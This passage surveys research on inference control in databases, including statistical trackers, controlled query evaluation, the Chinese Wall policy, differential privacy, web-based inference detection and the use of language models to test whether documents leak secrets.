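Ashby and colleagues object that keeping and analysing histories may be too cumbersome in practice. They also say that the method detects only a very limited type of inference, because it assumes that a violation always shows up in the audit records as abnormal behaviour. The desert airfield deduction, however, takes two ordinary lookups. It is also hard to decide how long to keep the records. If Acme deletes them after a month, a patient user can read the project description in March and the client's address in May. If it keeps them for ever, they grow without limit,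 and the system may refuse an employee an address because of something she read years ago and has forgotten. Ashby and colleagues do see a side benefit, since users may be less inclined to attempt an inference if they think the system will discover it.

They add that auditing does not address collusion. If Acme keeps a separate history for each user, one employee can look up the project and another the address, and neither history contains both. MITRE's processor resists this by keeping one history for all users at the same level. But it then treats all LOW users as if they told one another everything, so it may refuse to answer one employee because of a colleague's query, even if the two have never spoken.

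Binns proposed a check that needs no query history. When designers find a second path to a HIGH fact but cannot remove it, a program can re-examine the path each time someone changes one of its tables and alert the security officer if the path becomes active. The check detects when the stored data makes the inference possible, but not whether anyone has made it.

### Why refusing small queries fails

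Statistical databases have a similar problem, as the totals of political contributions showed. Even one detailed table can reveal individual records. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, by Adam and Wortmann, quotes a report that, in 1963, the US Census Bureau gave the American Medical Association statistics on 188 doctors in Illinois. The table had more than two dozen categories, each divided by specialty and area of residence, so it was possible to identify individual doctors.

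An obvious defence is to refuse any query that covers too few people. Denning, Denning and Schwartz, in *The Tracker*, show why this fails, using an invented college with twelve members. The seven men earn $104,000 in total. The five women are:

| Name | Department | Position | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |
| Dodd | Computer science | Professor | $15,000 |
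| Flynn | Statistics | Professor | $22,000 |
| Irons | Computer science | Student | $3,000 |
| Knapp | Mathematics | Professor | $25,000 |

Users of a database of twelve people's salaries may ask for totals but not for individual salaries. Suppose a user knows that Dodd is a woman and a professor of computer science, and wants to know her salary. The system refuses to give totals for fewer than two people. It also refuses totals for more than ten, because otherwise the user could find Dodd's salary by subtracting the total for the other eleven people, $179,000, from the total for all twelve, $194,000.

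The user can instead ask for two salary totals that the size limit allows. The five women together earn $90,000, and the four who are not professors of computer science earn $75,000. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary. The user can also ask for the two head counts to confirm that the groups differ by exactly one person.

The description "women who are not professors of computer science" is called an individual tracker, a method due to Jan Schlörer. A user needs a new one for each target. Denning and colleagues introduced the general tracker, a single description that works for everyone in the database. If the smallest permitted group has *k* members and the database has *n*, a general tracker is any description that fits between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people. Here that means between four and eight, so "men" will do. To find Dodd's salary, the user asks for these totals:

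- Dodd and all the men earn $119,000. (The user describes Dodd as "female professors of computer science".)
- Dodd and everyone who is not a man earn $90,000. This is the same as the total for the women, since Dodd is one of them.
- The men earn $104,000 and the women $90,000, which makes $194,000 for the whole college.

The first two totals together count Dodd twice and everyone else once. Subtracting the total for the college therefore leaves her salary: 119,000 + 90,000 − 194,000 = 15,000.

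A stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. If the smallest permitted group has four members, this database has no general tracker, but two overlapping descriptions ("mathematics" and "professors") still reveal Dodd's $50 political contribution. Denning and colleagues conclude that severe limits make a database useless for statistics without making it secure. Trackers are also easy to find by guessing. Schlörer calculated that if the values in each category are equally common, often more than 99% of the possible groups are general trackers.

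Both attacks use groups that overlap heavily. Dobkin and colleagues considered limiting the overlap between a user's queries. If each query must cover at least *K* people and any two may share at most *r*, a user needs at least 1 + (*K* − 1)/*r* queries to compromise the database. With *K* = 10 and *r* = 3, that minimum is only four. The limit also prevents the system from giving one user totals for both a group and part of it, such as all patients and those receiving a particular treatment. It does not stop users from cooperating, since one person can ask for the women's total and a friend can ask for the same total without Dodd.

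Another approach is to make the answers less exact. The Census Bureau publishes a separate copy of its data after removing names and addresses and then sampling the records, merging categories or adding noise. This suits users who want averages, but Ashby and colleagues warn that such changes damage the integrity of an ordinary database, where users often need exact values. It is also impossible to alter a sponsor's name slightly, whereas a slightly altered salary may still be useful in a survey.

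### Controlled query evaluation

Sicherman, de Jonge and van de Riet introduced the idea of a database censor in 1983, and it became the basis of controlled query evaluation. *Keeping Secrets in Incomplete Databases* (Biskup and Weibert, 2005) sets out a simple procedure for this. An administrator lists what a user must not learn, and a censor checks each answer to the user's questions before releasing it. The censor keeps a log of what the user knew at the start and the system's responses since then. If a true answer would combine with the log to reveal a secret, the censor refuses or lies.

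Refusing to answer a query can itself reveal a secret. Suppose it is secret that a client called Northgate sponsors Acme's desert project. A LOW user knows that only two clients, Northgate and Eastvale, have sites in the desert. She asks whether the sponsor has a desert site, and the system answers yes, which leaves two candidates. She then asks whether the sponsor is Eastvale. The true answer is no, which would reveal that the sponsor is Northgate, so the system refuses. But if Eastvale were the sponsor, the system would have said yes, because that fact is not on the list of secrets. A user who understands the policy can therefore conclude from the refusal that the sponsor is Northgate.

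A safe policy must give the same response to the second question in both cases:

| Policy | Response if the sponsor is Northgate | Response if the sponsor is Eastvale |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse only if the true answer is harmful | Refusal | Yes |
| Refuse if either possible answer is harmful | Refusal | Refusal |
| Lie if the true answer is harmful | Yes | Yes |

Only the first of the three policies leaks. To refuse safely, the censor must test both the true answer and the false one, and refuse if either would reveal a secret. The drawback is that users cannot learn that Eastvale is the sponsor, even when it is and they are allowed to know.

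Lying avoids that loss but can leave the system with no safe answer. Suppose Acme wants to keep the sponsor secret whether it is Northgate or Eastvale. The system truthfully says that the sponsor has a desert site, which narrows it to those two. If the user then asks whether it is Eastvale, "yes" points to one protected name and "no" points to the other. A censor that never refuses must therefore also protect the statement that the sponsor is one of the two, so it has to lie when asked about the desert site. It must also log its lies so that later answers don't contradict them.

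A censor that can both lie and refuse has more freedom. It can answer the first question truthfully and refuse the second, because either answer to the second would be harmful. If Northgate's name were the only secret, the censor could lie when Northgate was the sponsor and tell the truth when Eastvale was.

Biskup and Bonatti's *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation* (2002) treats refusal, lying and their combination in one framework and distinguishes two kinds of secret. With a potential secret, the user must not learn that a statement is true but may believe that it is false, while with a secrecy, the user must not learn whether it is true or false. Lying can protect a potential secret, because the system can always deny that Northgate is the sponsor. It cannot protect a secrecy from a user who knows the policy, because if the system always lied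 about Northgate, the user could ask directly and reverse the answer.

The database may also not contain the answer. Suppose a user asks whether Northgate is the sponsor. If the system answers "no" when Northgate is not the sponsor and "unknown" when it has no record, a refusal can only mean yes. Biskup and Weibert show in *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* that a system must refuse more often than seems necessary, sometimes even when the database doesn't contain the answer, because users could otherwise infer a secret from its replies.

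These policies protect the secrets on the list from users who reason from the contents of the log. If the log leaves out something the user already knew, the censor may release an answer that lets the user infer a secret. Two users with separate logs can again divide the questions between them.

### The Brewer–Nash policy

Brewer and Nash's Chinese Wall policy, published in 1989, also depends on what a person has already read, but enforcing it takes much less reasoning. It groups a consultancy's data by client and puts competing clients into the same conflict-of-interest class. Suppose the firm advises two banks, Alder and Birch, and an oil company, Cedar. A new consultant may read any client's data. Once she has read Alder's, she may not read Birch's, but she may still read Cedar's because oil companies are in a different class. A rule on writing also stops her from copying Alder's data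 into Cedar's files, where a colleague who advises Birch could read it. The policy is a history rule rather than an aggregation rule, since a bank regulator, who has no conflict of interest, could reasonably read both banks' files.

The system only has to remember which client in each class a person has chosen, and doesn't have to work out what someone could infer from the data. This works only because the firm can list its clients' competitors in advance. At Acme, a similar rule could stop anyone from reading both project descriptions and client addresses, but it would block many harmless combinations, and someone would have to identify the dangerous pair first.

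### The cost of checking a history exactly

For sums of salaries, a system can check the whole history exactly. Chin and Özsoyoğlu developed a method called audit expert, which Adam and Wortmann describe. It treats each total as a linear equation and tests whether the answers so far, together with the new one, determine anyone's salary. In the college example, the first total gives

Cook + Dodd + Flynn + Irons + Knapp = 90,000

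and the second would give

Cook + Flynn + Irons + Knapp = 75,000.

Subtracting one group from the other leaves only Dodd, so the system refuses the second query. It decides this from the names in each group, without using the salaries, so users learn nothing about anyone's salary from the refusal.

For a database with *L* records, the method takes O(*L*²) time to process each new query, so doubling the number of records can make the check take about four times as long. Adam and Wortmann consider the method suitable only for small databases. A later version needs O(*L*) time and space per query if users may ask only for ranges of consecutive records and have made fewer than *L* queries in total.

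The method handles only sums and prevents only exact disclosure. It would allow a first query for the total salary of the two women in computer science, which is $18,000. That total doesn't reveal Dodd's exact salary, but it shows that she earns at most $18,000.

Controlled query evaluation can protect secrets that follow from general rules, but its censor has to test whether the log implies a secret, which can take far more computation. Researchers have therefore looked for restricted cases where this test is faster. Tao, Slutzki and Honavar (2010), in *Secrecy-preserving query answering for instance checking in EL*, give a polynomial-time algorithm that checks, in a simple logic called EL, whether a new answer and all previous answers together would let the user deduce a secret. Biskup, Hartmann and colleagues, in *Efficient Inference Control for Open Relational Queries*, reduce this test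 to an ordinary access-control check for certain relational queries, including those that return a list of values rather than yes or no.

A system can also save work by tracking only the data involved in particular secrets, as Motro and colleagues did when they counted rows. Jessica Staddon's dynamic inference control, published in 2003, applies a similar idea to inference channels. The designer identifies in advance the items that make up each channel. As a user reads those items, the system blocks the user's access to the last ones needed to complete the inference. The work for each query depends on the length of the channel, not on how many queries the user has made. The scheme also limits collusion by counting what groups of users have read between them. But it can protect only the channels that the designer has found, so it depends on the kind of search that DISSECT and similar tools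 carry out.

More recent work avoids making answers depend on the order of the questions. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes an optimal censor as a largest possible set of statements that a system can disclose without violating its policy. There may be several such sets. If users may learn the name of ship number 1 or its captain, but not both, one optimal censor includes the name and another includes the captain. MITRE's processor would disclose whichever the user asked for first. Under the approach that AIhub describes, the system discloses only statements that are in every optimal censor, so it withholds both the name and the captain.

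## Knowledge from outside the system

Even a perfect record of someone's queries leaves out what they knew before they logged on. Most research on multilevel databases set this knowledge aside by adopting the closed-world assumption, which confines both the reasoning and its conclusion to the database. Besides common sense, which the desert airfield deduction needs, Ashby and colleagues list three kinds of knowledge that the assumption leaves out. At Acme, they might include:

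- What the data means to people who work with it. Staff may know that a project number starting with 7 indicates a military client, although no table records this.
- Specialist knowledge. An optics engineer may recognise that the specification of a "survey camera" would suit a missile sensor.
- Common knowledge, such as which company owns the desert airfield.

It is easier to include this knowledge in a security policy than to enforce the policy. Under a rule that Thuraisingham proposed in 1987, a user may read an item only if their clearance is high enough and the item reveals nothing unauthorised when combined with everything they have already read and learned from the outside world. This rule would cover the desert airfield, but applying it would require a record of what each user has learned elsewhere. MITRE's constraint processor could store outside facts, but someone had to think of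 them and enter them.

Ashby and colleagues took their conclusion that the inference problem has no general solution from a 1994 paper by Leonard Binns. A system cannot account for external knowledge or human reasoning, and these are separate obstacles. Even if Acme could list every fact its staff knew, the staff might still reason by analogy or from a rule of thumb that no program includes, and a program that reasoned perfectly would still lack the facts that people learn in conversation. Binns's limit also differs from the undecidability of first-order logic, because unlimited computing time would not supply a missing fact.

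Outside knowledge has exposed real records. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe how Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. The state's Group Insurance Commission had released medical data without names, but with each patient's zip code, date of birth and sex. The voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, gave the same three details with names. Six voters shared his date of birth, three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his zip code. A search of the medical database alone could not have found this inference channel, because the channel depended on the voter list.

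### Salaries and other things that colleagues know

Lipton and Wong (1984), in *Lower Level Inference Control in Statistical Database Systems*, give an example with four employees. The salaries are presumably in thousands of dollars:

| Name | Sex | Profession | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalton | F | Electrical engineer | 36 |
| Jones | M | Programmer | 20 |
| Rankin | M | Electrical engineer | 18 |
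| Smith | F | Programmer | 26 |

The database hides the salary column but releases three statistics. The total is 100, the mean for men is 19 and the mean for programmers is 23. Writing each salary as an initial, a user therefore knows that:

*D* + *J* + *R* + *S* = 100

*J* + *R* = 38

*J* + *S* = 46

The second and third equations give *R* = 38 − *J* and *S* = 46 − *J*. Putting these into the first gives *D* = 16 + *J*. Since nobody has a negative salary, Jones earns between 0 and 38, and Dalton earns between 16 and 54. (In a revised version, Lipton and Wong print the upper limit as 46. But if Jones earned 38, Rankin nothing and Smith 8, Dalton would earn 54 and all three statistics would still be correct.)

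A user who knows that Jones earns 20 can conclude that Dalton earns exactly 36. Each of the four employees can work out the other three salaries from their own, because any one salary determines the rest. A tracker needs only permitted totals to find a salary, but here the user must also know one of the salaries. A check like audit expert would approve all three statistics, since they don't determine anyone's salary by themselves.

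Less precise knowledge also helps a user infer salaries. If a user assumes that nobody in these jobs earns less than 15, then Jones must earn at least 15 and at most 23, because otherwise Rankin would earn less than 15. Dalton's salary must then be between 31 and 39, which narrows the range from 38 to 8.

Lipton and Wong describe several other inferences of this kind. If the number of male programmers equals the number of male programmers over 30, anyone who knows that John Smith is a male programmer can infer that he is over 30. In another example, someone who knows that Pine Bluff, Arkansas, has won the National Bowling Conference 25 times in 30 years can guess that many of its residents have had shoulder operations, without seeing any medical records.

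Hiding selected values can fail for the same reason. In another example, type of dwelling is secret and single people usually live in apartments, so the database hides the marital status of everyone who is single. But users know that the possible values are single, married, divorced and widowed, so if they see only the last three, they can guess that a blank means "single". Lipton and Wong would also hide the least common of the remaining values, so that a blank could mean either that value or "single". This makes the guess less certain, but if 90 of the blanks are single people and 10 are widowed, "single" is still right nine times out of ten.

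They argue that, once designers know which data depends on which, ordinary access controls can prevent all such inferences. They suggest finding these dependencies by analysing data on similar populations and using expert systems. Intuition can be a poor guide, as in their example, where an analysis shows that the value of a person's car is a strong indicator of salary, and a better one than occupation. They also advise security managers to monitor what particular users know about the people in the database. However, their method works only if managers know every dependency, which Binns's conclusion implies is impossible.

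The same paper proposes a text processor that gives each clause of a sentence its own security level and joins the clauses that a reader may see into a grammatical sentence. One example sentence lists the forces in an operation, including 5,182 men of the "101st airborne rangers" and six A-7 aircraft, and some readers see it without the numbers. Lipton and Wong say that nobody can infer the missing clauses from the result. The grammar may not reveal them, but a reader who knows the usual size of the unit can estimate how many men took part.

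### Marks's test for outside reasoning

In *Inference in MLS database systems* (1996), Donald Marks proposed a way to deal with outside knowledge without listing it. He claims to provide the first assurance that such knowledge does not help users get around a database's inference controls.

He considers a chain of reasoning that starts with LOW data in the database, passes through facts outside it, and ends with HIGH data in the database. The system can't follow the middle of the chain, but it has both ends and can test whether one implies the other. The test uses material implication, a notion from formal logic. "If A, then B" holds in this sense unless there is a case where A is true and B is false. With invented entries, Acme's records might be:

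| Project | Test site (LOW) | Sponsor (HIGH) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Northgate |
| 2 | Desert | Northgate |
| 3 | Coast | Eastvale |
| 4 | Coast | Northgate |

Every desert project has Northgate as its sponsor, so the system reports that a user might infer "Northgate" from "desert". A LOW user could make that inference after reading in a newspaper that Northgate owns the desert range, but the system can detect the possibility from the project data alone.

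"Coast" does not imply "Eastvale", because Project 4 is a counterexample. No sound argument can lead from one to the other, whatever outside facts it uses, since the same argument would give the wrong sponsor for Project 4. According to Marks, therefore, if one set of data does not imply another, no chain of reasoning connects them.

Marks looks for the implications using knowledge discovery techniques, which search data for patterns. His algorithm treats queries as descriptions of sets of data, groups queries that have the same inference properties, and searches a graph of these groups for rules that lead from LOW data to HIGH data.

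The argument is ingenious, but its guarantee is narrower than it appears because, as Marks recognises, an implication can be a coincidence. If Acme had only one project on the coast, "coast" would imply that project's sponsor even if the location and the sponsor were unrelated. Such coincidences are more common when fewer rows match a description. The name "Project 3" matches only one row, so it implies everything in that row. A system that counted such implications would raise an alarm about every project, but ignoring them would mean missing the user who once met Eastvale's staff at the Project 3 trials.

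The test can also miss conclusions that are likely but not certain. If Northgate sponsors nine of ten desert projects, the tenth is a counterexample, so "desert" no longer implies "Northgate". A LOW user who guesses Northgate for any desert project will still be right 90% of the time. Under the SRI group's definitions, this would be a probabilistic channel if Acme's limit were below 90%, but Marks's test would report nothing.

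As Marks states, the test also needs both ends of the chain to be in the database. He drops the closed-world assumption for the steps in between but keeps it for the conclusion. Like second-path analysis, the test therefore cannot protect a secret that the database does not hold, such as a planned merger that nobody has recorded yet.

### Dwork's impossibility result

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. Cynthia Dwork showed in *Differential Privacy* (2006), with a proof she developed with Moni Naor, that no useful database can meet this standard for every outside fact that someone might already know.

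Cynthia Dwork's example concerns the height of Terry Gross, an American radio presenter. Suppose that Gross's height is secret, but someone knows she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. They can infer little about her height without knowing that average. If a database publishes the average heights of women of different nationalities, they can work out her height exactly, even if Gross is neither Lithuanian nor in the database.

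The general proof constructs a harmful outside fact for any useful release. Single digits are enough to show how it works:

1. A useful release must contain something that readers could not predict. Suppose this is the digit 5, and that before the release all ten digits seemed equally likely.
2. Suppose the secret is the digit 7. Add the two digits and keep only the last digit of the sum, which is 2. This 2 is the outside fact.
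3. A reader who has only the 2 learns nothing about the secret, because any secret digit could have produced it. A reader who also has the release looks for the digit that gives a sum ending in 2 when added to 5, and finds 7.

The reader already holds a coded message, and the released digit works like its key. Real data is rarely perfectly unpredictable, so the full proof uses an extractor, a mathematical tool that produces nearly random digits from the data.

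The outside fact in the proof is contrived, and nobody is likely to know the last digit of such a sum. Dwork proves that for every useful release there is some fact that would cause harm when combined with it, but the proof doesn't show how likely an actual reader is to know that fact. This bears on Pozen's complaint about mosaic claims. An agency can correctly say of any record worth reading that some adversary could conceivably hold the missing piece, so the claim is no reason to withhold one record rather than another. The agency needs evidence about what adversaries are likely to know.

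### What differential privacy promises instead

Dwork's alternative, differential privacy, does not depend on what readers know. It limits how much any one person's record can affect what the system releases. Let *D*₁ and *D*₂ be two databases that differ only in one person's record, and let *K* be the procedure that produces the answers, which includes some randomness. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any such pair and any set *S* of possible outputs:

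Pr[*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*]

If ε is 0.1, including a person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. For a head count, the system can achieve this by adding random noise that changes the answer by 10 on average. That hardly matters in a survey of 100,000 people.

Differential privacy does not keep Gross's height secret from someone who knows how it compares with the Lithuanian average. The average would be almost the same without any one woman's record, so the system may publish it. Differential privacy guarantees each person that contributing a record adds very little to their risk. This guarantee holds whatever outside facts a reader has, which is why Dwork's own proof does not rule it out.

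Facts about a project or a merger are different because they usually affect many records. Suppose 50 travel claims, invoices and meeting notes all point to a merger between Acme and Northgate. If each document counts as one record and ε is 0.1, removing any single document barely changes the probability of an output. But an output could be up to *e*⁵, or about 148, times more likely with all 50 documents than without them. Differential privacy is designed to let through patterns that many records share, such as this merger.

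Acme could treat everything about the merger as one record, but then someone would have to find every document that bears on it, which is the original problem. Acme would also have to add enough noise to hide the whole group of documents. An assistant that answered under this rule could not reliably tell users anything specific about a single project, secret or not. Noise is acceptable in an average, but not when a user needs an exact fact such as a client's address.

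### Using the web as a substitute for readers' knowledge

Since no system can protect against every outside fact, a more modest aim is to look for the facts that readers are likely to have. Staddon, Golle and Zimny (2007), in *Web-Based Inference Detection*, use the web for this. Their tools check a document before its owner releases it:

1. The software extracts the most distinctive keywords from the document.
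2. It searches the web, or another large collection, for pages that contain various subsets of those keywords.
3. It looks in those pages for keywords that are not in the original document.
4. It uses these extra keywords to estimate how likely certain inferences are, and flags the dangerous ones for a person to review.

*Web-based Inference Detection* (Chow, Golle and Staddon, 2007), a set of slides on the same approach, gives an example from a declassified FBI report. Most web pages that contain the words "sibling", "Saudi" and "magnate" also contain the name Osama bin Laden. Blacking out his name but leaving those three words would therefore not hide whom the passage was about. The slides treat the strength of an inference as a conditional probability. For example, if 200 pages contain the three words and 150 of those contain the name, the strength is 0.75.

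Staddon and colleagues ran two experiments. In one, they estimated the risk that readers could identify the author of an anonymous document. In the other, they tested whether the tools could detect a document's link to a sensitive topic. They report early successes but describe the experiments as simple. Three years later, in *The web as a privacy lab*, Chow, Fang and colleagues (2010) argued more broadly for this kind of testing. People had already used the web to identify anonymous bloggers and to recover what officials had removed from government records. The researchers argue that if web data can expose secrets, document owners can use it to find the breach first.

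Unlike AERIE, the method does not need an expert to write down facts about backhoes and construction sites. But Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the web is an incomplete substitute for human knowledge. It might show that Northgate owns the desert range, but probably not when a particular Acme employee started work. Words appearing together are also only a rough sign of an inference. If one page links the airfield to a holding company and another links that company to Northgate, a search for pages that mention both the airfield and Northgate may find nothing. And if Acme sends distinctive phrases from a secret contract to a public search engine, the test itself reveals part of the contract. Searching a private copy of the web pages would avoid this.

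### Language models as test readers

A language model can stand in for a LOW reader more directly. It has absorbed a great deal of public knowledge in training, and it can work through several steps of an argument. It also reads ordinary text, so it does not need the schema or declared types that DISSECT relied on. To test whether its LOW documents reveal the desert project's sponsor, Acme could proceed as follows:

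1. Ask the model who the sponsor is without giving it any of Acme's documents. This shows what it already knows or can guess.
2. Ask again with the LOW documents, and have the model list the passages that support its answer.
3. Compare both sets of answers with the HIGH contract.
4. If the documents helped, withhold one or more of the supporting passages and repeat the test, because there may be another route to the same conclusion.

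A model's answers vary, so each question needs several attempts. With eight clients, random guessing would be right about one time in eight. If the model were right in 3 of 20 attempts without the documents and 18 of 20 with them, the documents would clearly be revealing the sponsor. The comparison resembles Denning and Morgenstern's INFER measure, but it does not require calculating a user's uncertainty because it measures how one particular reader performs.

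Robin Staab, Mark Vero and colleagues at ETH Zurich built a similar test into a tool for anonymising text, described in *Large Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2025). One model tries to infer personal details about the writer of a text, such as age or home town, and explains its reasoning. A model then rewrites the text to remove the clues, and the process repeats. They found that this protected writers better than commercial anonymisation software did and kept the text more useful. They aimed to protect one person's details in that person's own writing. A company's documents are harder to protect because the clues may be scattered over thousands of files and the designer cannot rewrite other people's invoices.

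A successful inference is strong evidence that a collection leaks, provided that the model could not already name the sponsor without the documents. A failed inference is weaker evidence that the collection is safe, because the model may have missed a connection that a better model or a patient employee would find. The model also lacks the private knowledge of Acme's staff. Acme could give it some of this knowledge, such as when each employee started work, but has to decide what to include. Acme also has to list the protected facts in advance, as AERIE required, so that the tester knows which questions to ask. The results need a HIGH label because a report that explains how to deduce the sponsor is more dangerous than the documents it cites.

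### When the assistant supplies the missing fact

The older research assumed that outside knowledge varied from user to user. The optics engineer might recognise a missile sensor, but the accountant would not. A document assistant brings the same broad knowledge to both. If the accountant asks for a summary of the project, the assistant may explain what the camera's specification suggests, which the accountant would never have thought to ask about.

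This affects how designers should judge how serious a channel is. In the SRI method, an assumption has a higher cost if a user is less likely to know it. Acme might once have accepted a channel that depended on an obscure fact about optics, because few of its LOW users knew any optics. With an assistant, that fact should have a low cost for everyone, and so should most facts in textbooks and newspapers. If the assistant can search the web, this includes facts too recent for its training data.

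Users still know different private facts, such as Jones's salary or a colleague's start date. The assistant has these facts only if they appear in a permitted document or the user types them into a question. Jones might mean no harm by asking whether his salary of 20 is fair, but if the assistant also has the three statistics, it then has enough information to calculate Dalton's salary.

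## Data mining as an inference threat in the 1990s

Data mining software searches large collections of records for patterns that nobody has specified in advance, and these patterns can sometimes substitute for outside knowledge that a user lacks. The tools for checking database designs looked for routes to secrets that somebody had already labelled or listed, but data mining may produce a damaging conclusion that the data's owner never thought to protect.

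In *Knowledge Discovery in Databases*, Frawley, Piatetsky-Shapiro and Matheus expected data mining to come into wide use in the 1990s. Daniel O'Leary warned in 1991 that it could threaten database security. In August 1995, T. Y. Lin, Thomas Hinke, Donald Marks and Bhavani Thuraisingham, who had all worked on inference or aggregation, held a conference panel on the subject, published as *Security and Data Mining* (1995). They saw data mining as both a source of new inference channels and a way to detect intruders.

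### Support and confidence

Much of the concern was about association rules, which have the form "if A, then B". Rakesh Agrawal, Tomasz Imielinski and Arun Swami published a method for finding them in 1993. Two numbers describe the strength of a rule:

- Support is the proportion of all records that contain both A and B.
- Confidence is the proportion of the records containing A that also contain B.

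Suppose Acme has finished 200 projects, and LOW users may see who sponsored them. Northgate sponsored 20. Twelve of the 200 projects bought a certain calibration lamp, and nine of those twelve were Northgate's. The rule "if a project bought the lamp, Northgate sponsored it" has a support of 9/200, or 4.5%, and a confidence of 9/12, or 75%.

The new desert project's sponsor is HIGH, but LOW purchase records show that the project has bought the lamp. A user who knew only how many projects Northgate had sponsored would estimate a 10% chance that it sponsored this one. The rule raises the estimate to 75%, if new projects resemble old ones. The user doesn't need to know why Northgate's projects use the lamp, and a designer probably wouldn't think to protect the purchase records.

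Three of the lamp projects had other sponsors, so this is the kind of probabilistic channel that Marks's test misses. The SRI group had found likelihoods hard to estimate, but a mining program estimates them by counting records. Clifton and Marks (1996) point out in *Security and Privacy Implications of Data Mining* that even a rule with 25% confidence can harm a business, although existing inference techniques would ignore it because it isn't strictly true.

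### BigMart and the paper company

The main example is an invented supermarket chain, BigMart. A supplier called Dedtrees Paper offers BigMart lower prices in return for access to its customer purchase records, so that Dedtrees can plan its production and deliveries. BigMart agrees.

Dedtrees then mines the records. It finds that customers who buy cold remedies later buy facial tissues, which helps it stock the shelves in time. It also finds that people who buy skim milk tend to buy paper from a rival, Green. Dedtrees offers customers 50 cents off skim milk when they buy its products, and Green's sales fall. Green raises its prices to BigMart, and Dedtrees, now facing less competition, no longer offers such a good deal. BigMart starts to lose business to other supermarkets.

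BigMart was willing to share individual purchase records, none of which was secret, but would have wanted to protect the general pattern. A statistical database has the opposite aim.

Companies face similar problems when they share commercial data. In *Identifying Security Holes in OLAP Applications*, Steger, Günzel and Bauer describe one at GfK, a German market-research company that collects sales figures from shops and sells summaries. If an area has only two department stores, either one can subtract its own sales of a product from the area's total to learn its competitor's sales. This takes one query and no data mining, but it also depends on a customer using purchased data in a way the seller did not intend.

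Clifton and Marks suggest several remedies:

- **Limiting access.** A system could restrict how much data each user retrieves, as in the method of Motro and colleagues for counting rows. But Clifton and Marks acknowledge that nobody knew how much was too much.
- **Fuzzing the data.** The owner could introduce selective errors that spoil the patterns but leave the data accurate enough for its intended use. This requires the owner to specify how accurate it has to be.
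- **Eliminating unneeded groupings.** If a company assigns telephone numbers in order of location, neighbouring numbers may show who works together. Assigning them at random removes this clue, and the telephones work just as well.
- **Augmenting the data.** The owner could add extra entries, but they must not be obvious, or users could remove them and recover the original.

BigMart could also audit Dedtrees's queries. That would do little good if Dedtrees had permission to copy the records, because it could mine the copy on its own computers.

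An owner who knows how a mining program decides which rules are interesting can tailor data to defeat that program. Clifton and Marks suggest publishing data with no rules that the program would report, or with false rules that hide the real ones. A different program might still find the real rules.

They also suggest that owners mine their own data before releasing it and look for rules that lead from public to sensitive information. For example, BigMart might remove brand names and release only the type of each product. If Dedtrees knows that Green dominates one type, it can still work out which other products Green's customers buy. BigMart could discover this by trying to deduce the brands from the data it planned to release. However, the test covers only the programs and outside facts that BigMart thinks to use.

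### Limiting the size of a sample

Clifton and Marks called for a theory of data mining that would show which data was difficult to mine. Clifton later took up this question in *Protecting Against Data Mining Through Samples* (2000), which considers a data owner who does not know which conclusions need protection. He proposes releasing so little data that an adversary cannot trust any rule found in it.

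His example is a secret aircraft. An adversary knows that bases X and Y support it and wants to know whether a third base, called SB, does too. The database lists orders for fuel and food, and Clifton takes a sample of eight of the eleven orders:

| Base | All orders | Orders in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| SB | 2 fuel | 2 fuel |
| X | 2 fuel | 2 fuel |
| Y | 1 fuel | None |
| A | 1 fuel, 2 food | 1 fuel |
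| B | 1 fuel, 2 food | 1 fuel, 2 food |

In the full table, SB, X and Y order only fuel, so SB probably supports the aircraft as well. In the sample, Y is missing and A appears to order only fuel. An adversary who looks for what A and X have in common will be misled, because A does not support the aircraft. But a different sample of the same size could have left out some of B's orders and kept the pattern. Clifton therefore needed a general result about sample size.

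He took one from pattern recognition theory, which deals with classifiers. A classifier here is a set of rules that sorts cases into two groups, such as bases that support the aircraft and bases that do not. The limit depends on two quantities:

- ε is the error rate that the owner wants to impose on the adversary.
- *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of the kind of classifier the adversary uses. This is the largest number of cases that such classifiers could sort into two groups in every possible way, so it is higher for more complex classifiers.

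Suppose that a perfect classifier of this kind exists. In the version of the argument that Clifton (2000) gives in *Using Sample Size to Limit Exposure to Data Mining*, the owner may release at most this many cases:

(*V* − 1) / (12ε)

If the random sample is smaller than that limit, then for at least one possible distribution of the data, the adversary has at least a 50% chance of learning a classifier that is wrong at least ε of the time. The adversary can only guess about patterns that do not appear in the sample.

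In Clifton's calculation, one case is a full year of orders from one base. The adversary describes each year by whether fuel orders are far above, close to or far below food orders, and by whether the total is high or low. That makes six patterns. Since a classifier can assign each pattern to either group, *V* is 6. To impose an error rate of 40%, the owner calculates

(6 − 1) / (12 × 0.4) ≈ 1.04

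and may release one year of orders from one base. Clifton's conference paper has 4 in place of 12 and allows three.

If the adversary instead uses the exact number of fuel and food orders in each month, with up to two of each, there are nine possibilities a month and 9¹², or about 282 billion, for a year. The limit then rises to about 59 billion cases. An owner could therefore release every order ever made to someone who looks for exact patterns, but only one case to someone who looks for rough ones, and has to guess which kind of adversary to expect. Clifton says that the limits do not depend on the adversary's outside knowledge, but someone who already suspects that fuel is the important clue has fewer patterns to consider, which lowers *V*.

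The guarantee is also limited because it applies to some possible distribution of the data, not necessarily the owner's. Clifton argues that the distributions that hinder the adversary are plausible, since the information that leads to a secret is often a small part of a database. Even so, the adversary might learn the right rule from a small sample. Clifton aims to make adversaries doubt their results enough that mining no longer seems worth the effort.

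The method assumes a random sample, so it does not cover users who choose their own queries. Several small samples count as a single large sample, so the system must track what it has released. Clifton therefore suggests fairly narrow uses, such as giving realistic test data to software developers who lack clearance, or estimating the damage after someone has leaked part of a database.

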